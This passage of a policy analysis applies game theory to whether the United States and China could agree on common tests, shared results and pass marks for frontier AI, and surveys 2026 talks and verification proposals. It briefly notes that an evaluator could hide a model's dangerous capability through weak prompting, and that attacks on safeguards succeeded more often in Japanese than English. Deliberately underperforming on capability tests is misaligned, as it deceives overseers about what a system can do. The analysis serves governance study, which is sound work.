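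Choosing between the two methods is difficult because each government would like the other to give way. If they don't talk, they could easily choose different methods. Let *q* be the probability that China picks the American method. The United States then has an expected payoff of 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from the American method and 2(1 − *q*) from the Chinese one. These are equal when *q* is one quarter, and the same calculation applies to China. In this equilibrium, each side sticks to its own method three-quarters of the time. They choose the same method in only three cases out of eight, and each gets 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it could have had by accepting the other's method.

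The two governments can resolve much of this by talking. They could split the work, with American experts drafting the hacking test and Chinese experts drafting the biological weapons test. If the two tests matter equally, each side gets an average of 2.5.

The value of a common method is harder to estimate. American and Chinese developers sell relatively little in each other's home markets, so a shared test would save them less than shared tests save pesticide makers. A better reason for a shared method is that it would help governments understand each other's warnings. If Chinese officials tell American officials that a new model solved 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the Americans need to know which tasks and how many attempts the model had.

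### When a test reveals a weapon

The payoffs change if sharing a method exposes military secrets. A good hacking test shows which models could break into an enemy's networks, and its tasks reveal what the tester considers important. Suppose this exposure lowers each side's payoff by 2 points whenever they share a method. If both use the American method, the United States now gets 1 and China gets 0. If each keeps its own method, each gets 1.

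At a cost of 2 points, each government does better with its own method, whatever the other does. Splitting the work does not help either, because it would be worth only 0.5 points to each (2.5 minus the cost of 2). If the cost were 1.25 points, neither would accept the other's method outright, but a split would be worth 1.25 points to each, slightly more than going alone.

Governments can reduce the drawbacks of cooperation by sharing less. They could agree on how to count attempts and calculate margins of error without exchanging any hacking tasks or results. But if they also promise to report what their models can do, each may gain by hiding a result.

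Suppose both governments have adopted the same method and promised to report dangerous capabilities. If both report honestly, each gets 3. If both hide their results, each gets 1. If only one hides, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, because the one that hides learns about its rival and gives nothing away. Each government therefore does better by hiding, whether the other reports honestly (4 instead of 3) or hides (1 instead of 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties both end up worse off because each follows its own interest.

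Inspection can make hiding a result less attractive. If a government that hides a result is caught with probability *p*, and the agreement then collapses and leaves it with 1, hiding is worth 4 − 3*p* on average. Honesty is worth 3, so a one-in-three chance of getting caught makes the two equally attractive. If the hidden capability is worth 10 instead of 4, that chance has to be about 78 per cent. Modest checks might therefore support honest reports about amateurs and biological weapons, where neither army gains much from secrecy, but probably not about the best cyberweapon either side has.

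### Procedures, results and pass marks

The two games suggest separating three agreements that people often discuss as one.

| Agreement on | What each side gives up | Gain from cheating | The United States and China by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test procedures | Some control over the wording | Small | An expected exchange of best practices |
| Sharing results | Knowledge of what its models can do | Large for military capabilities | A channel for serious incidents |
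| Pass marks | Freedom to build or release a model | Large, especially for the side in the lead | No common mark announced |

Agreeing on test procedures is closest to a coordination game, because a laboratory that departs from them mostly makes its own results harder to use. Sharing results is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, though governments could begin with results on harmless capabilities or on models that anyone can download.

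Pass marks are the hardest to agree on because they constrain the two sides unequally. If a rule stops development above a certain score, the country that reaches the score first has to wait while its rival catches up. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May 2026 that it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. A government with that priority has an obvious reason to accept common tests but not a common limit on scores.

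### The talks between Washington and Beijing

At the Beijing summit that month, the two governments discussed a protocol of best practices for keeping criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. This is a promising place to start because neither government benefits from such misuse. But according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit before Washington had issued any matching statement.

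On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that they did not discuss chip export controls. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that accusations of AI theft were among the obstacles, but that experts saw some room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as poor cybersecurity.

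Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the channel at their Washington summit a few days later, and both governments confirmed it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

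Those gaps are partly a testing problem. A government doesn't need a common testing method to report that a model broke into a hospital's computers, but to warn that a model could do so, it needs a measure of the model's ability that the other side understands and believes.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China just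 before the meeting.

The missing definition would be a serious problem for a limit on superintelligence, because nobody could tell when a model had reached the limit. It matters much less for testing whether a model can find flaws in banking software, because that test needs only a clear list of tasks and rules for running them.

Exchanging best practices also doesn't require a common method. A Chinese laboratory could read an American protocol, borrow a useful idea and carry on with its own tests. Some advocates of cooperation think this limited exchange is the right goal. The Carnegie Endowment recommends limited sharing, and considers approaches to testing for dangerous new capabilities among the most valuable things the United States and China could exchange. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes exchanging testing protocols and red-teaming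 techniques, and endorses "parallel" action. Parallel testing could make both countries' models safer while avoiding most of the drawbacks of exposure, but neither country could rely on the other's scores.

### Whether each side could check the other

Relying on those scores would require a way to check them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad promises into specific, checkable claims. Its Chinese and Western co-authors discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing, so the paper is a plan for further work.

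Suppose China reports that a particular model, with ten attempts per task, solved 31 per cent of an agreed set of hacking tasks. An American official would want to check four things:

- The laboratory tested the model it named, and not a weaker one.
- It used the agreed tasks and the agreed number of attempts.
- It reported the score correctly.
- It made a serious effort to bring out what the model could do.

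In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also wants third parties to run tests that others can replicate. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the newsletter amodo, recommends "structured transparency", in which governments agree on a few narrow claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else secret, including the test questions. This approach would combine technical tools, such as power monitors, with intelligence, audits and whistleblowers.

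The effort behind a test is much harder to verify. A laboratory could run the right model on the right tasks, report the true score and still hide a dangerous capability by using poor prompts. Cryptography could prove which prompts the laboratory used, but not that better ones didn't exist. A common procedure would have to require a minimum amount of tuning, and would preferably let the other side suggest prompts for the laboratory to try.

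*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about checking compliance with AI rules in general. It finds that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need major investment. This finding gives only limited support to an agreement on capability scores, because it is harder to check whether an evaluator tried hard enough than whether a data centre follows a rule.

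### OpenAI's call for American leadership

OpenAI published its call for American-led standards on 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the UN. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council a few days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026). The standards would extend to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build increasingly capable successors by themselves, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted Washington to work with other countries and use existing bodies such as CAISI, the US testing centre now called CAISSI.

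OpenAI does not necessarily want to exclude China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Lehane had said in May that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member. In the first game, this would mean asking China to accept a payoff of 2 so that the United States can have 3. China might reasonably agree if the alternative were 1 and it believed the United States would never give way.

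China has several reasons to refuse American leadership on test methods. CAISSI no longer publishes its evaluations, and White House officials have a growing role in running it. If CAISSI controlled the method, Beijing would have to trust results that outsiders can't check. China can also organise other countries around its own rules. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, according to the World Internet Conference. A joint drafting committee with alternating chairs would be easier for China to accept than American leadership, and the United States would give up little if the committee dealt only with test procedures.

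OpenAI wants shared pass marks as well as shared procedures. On 9 September Lehane called for governments to establish shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. OpenAI's June proposal for federal law was weaker on this point because its evaluator could not block a model's deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company may have become more willing to accept limits over the summer, but it is harder to specify who could enforce a shared limit against OpenAI than to call for one.

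### Three possible groups

The two AI states could write methods with others. Fort compared three groups in 2024. The smallest consists of the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a summit in May of that year: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. The second adds China. The third is a globally inclusive body. Her model for it is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024.

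| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards, according to Fort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Tests, measurements and safety thresholds |
| Seoul signatories and China | Medium | Medium | High | Company processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive body | Low | High | Low | Terminology and links between systems |

Events since then support part of this assessment. The Network has nearly the same members as the Seoul group, except that it includes Kenya and not Germany or Italy, and it has produced the most detailed guidance on testing. The United States and China began with an incident channel, which is close to the example Fort gave for them. But she was too hopeful about thresholds, because like-minded governments have tested models together three times and still have not agreed on the score at which a model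 counts as dangerous.

Fort's "medium" rating for the legitimacy of the group with China also depends on who takes part. She suggests that China may be reluctant to join a forum full of American allies, and that the US and Chinese institutes could work alone to keep the process fast. But this would remove most of the other participants that made the larger group more legitimate. She expects such talks to be private and to largely exclude companies, civil society and developing countries.

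Political suspicion is probably a bigger obstacle than speed. Fort describes American fears that China manipulates international organisations, and thinks a smaller forum might avoid those fears. The two governments were willing to meet in a smaller forum for the 2026 talks, but neither has yet shown that it will let the other edit its tests.

These groups can also work in sequence. Fort proposes that the Seoul group could write a method and then submit it to SC 42. The Network could use the same route for its guidance while the United States and China discuss a few tests separately. SC 42 includes both countries, so each would have a chance to object before a method became an international standard. The main drawback is the time this takes, so the route best suits the stable parts of a method, such as how to report uncertainty.

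### Whether other states would follow

Small groups have spread their rules for medicines and banks mainly by controlling markets that outsiders wanted to enter. In AI, the United States and China are mostly sellers, so they can offer access to models instead of access to customers. In July, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

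Such an offer would attract a government that badly wants the best models, but less so if another supplier set fewer conditions. A country that rejects an American test could download a Chinese model that is a few months behind, which would be good enough for most ministries and hospitals. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators already emphasise China's AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South. If the United States and China wrote a method together, other countries would not have this alternative, so agreement between the two would do a lot to persuade them to accept the method.

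American allies may also be reluctant to take part. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. The EU has its own law and a large market, and several of these governments have already promised in the Paris Declaration to build a common evaluation framework without either AI state. An invitation-only group would also have trouble getting its method recognised as an international standard under trade law.

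Developers have good reason to support a single method, because separate tests in every market would slow each release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls on governments to align their evaluation specifications and run joint tests. Governments would then recognise credible assessments from abroad where the requirements and methods are equivalent. This resembles the OECD's system for chemicals, in which a government accepts foreign data but makes its own decision about the product.

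Recognition would be especially useful to countries without a testing laboratory. A regulator in Ghana could accept a report from Singapore and spend its small budget studying how local hospitals use the model. In practice, most states would adopt a frontier testing method by accepting results rather than running the tests themselves. They would need good reasons to trust the foreign laboratory, and they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

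### Objections to tests written by a few

Wide adoption of a bad method would do harm. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and that a certificate may not apply after the developer changes the system. A small group of states can't settle the science by agreeing on a method, but it can give each version of the method an expiry date and require laboratories to repeat a test after major changes. This would at least stop an obsolete test from becoming permanent.

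Company influence is another problem, because developers benefit from tests that their own models pass, and the people who best understand the models often work for developers. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The usual defence of industry involvement is that tests written without it would be worse. Microsoft, for instance, wants governments to build on existing industry practice but keep authority over requirements and important decisions.

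Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a reasonable way to divide the work. Only non-industry money would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while developers would pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Writing a specification costs much less than running large tests, so governments could probably afford it. They would still need enough experts of their own to recognise when a company's technical objection was really a commercial one.

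A larger membership alone would not solve this. Fort warns that the national institutes in SC 42 mostly lack deep AI expertise and gather views from domestic organisations, which could lead to capture by industry. A committee of 39 countries could therefore hear repeatedly from the same few companies. Fort proposes that government AI institutes advise the national delegations, but this would help only in countries that have such institutes.

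People in excluded countries also complain that nobody will test the models in their languages or for their uses. The evidence for this is strong. In one of the Network's exercises, attacks on a model's safeguards succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. The group could reply that any country may add its own tests to a common core. That works for a rich country with a laboratory, but others would need money, computing power and help from abroad. They would also need to be involved early, because a literal translation can change what a question tests.

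Giving a model instructions in Swahili rather than English has little effect on whether it can exploit a flaw in a web server, though it may greatly affect whether the model's safeguards block the request. A small group of states could therefore write the first hacking tests without much harm to anyone else, but tests of safeguards need wider participation from the start.

Countries also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that people will distrust tests that cover the worries of companies and security agencies but leave out jobs, privacy and inequality. The World Internet Conference considers criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing current concerns and treats catastrophic risks as potentially severe but less well understood. A group that tests only for catastrophic risks could fairly answer that no single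 method can cover everything. It should then describe a good result narrowly, for example as "no serious help with biological weapons found", and never as "safe".

The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. The group would have to hide any test questions that could help an attacker, and the results can be just as sensitive. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that an organisation with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. If security agencies took over the work to protect it, outsiders would have even less reason to believe the findings.

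The group could follow the Canadian institute's proposal to publish methods and withhold only the sensitive questions. Cryptographic proofs could then show that a laboratory had used the agreed questions, but not that the questions were good. The best option is probably to let a few trusted experts from countries outside the group examine the questions under strict security rules, and to publish old questions once they are no longer dangerous. Some questions about biological weapons will always be dangerous, so most governments would have to trust those experts or reject the result.
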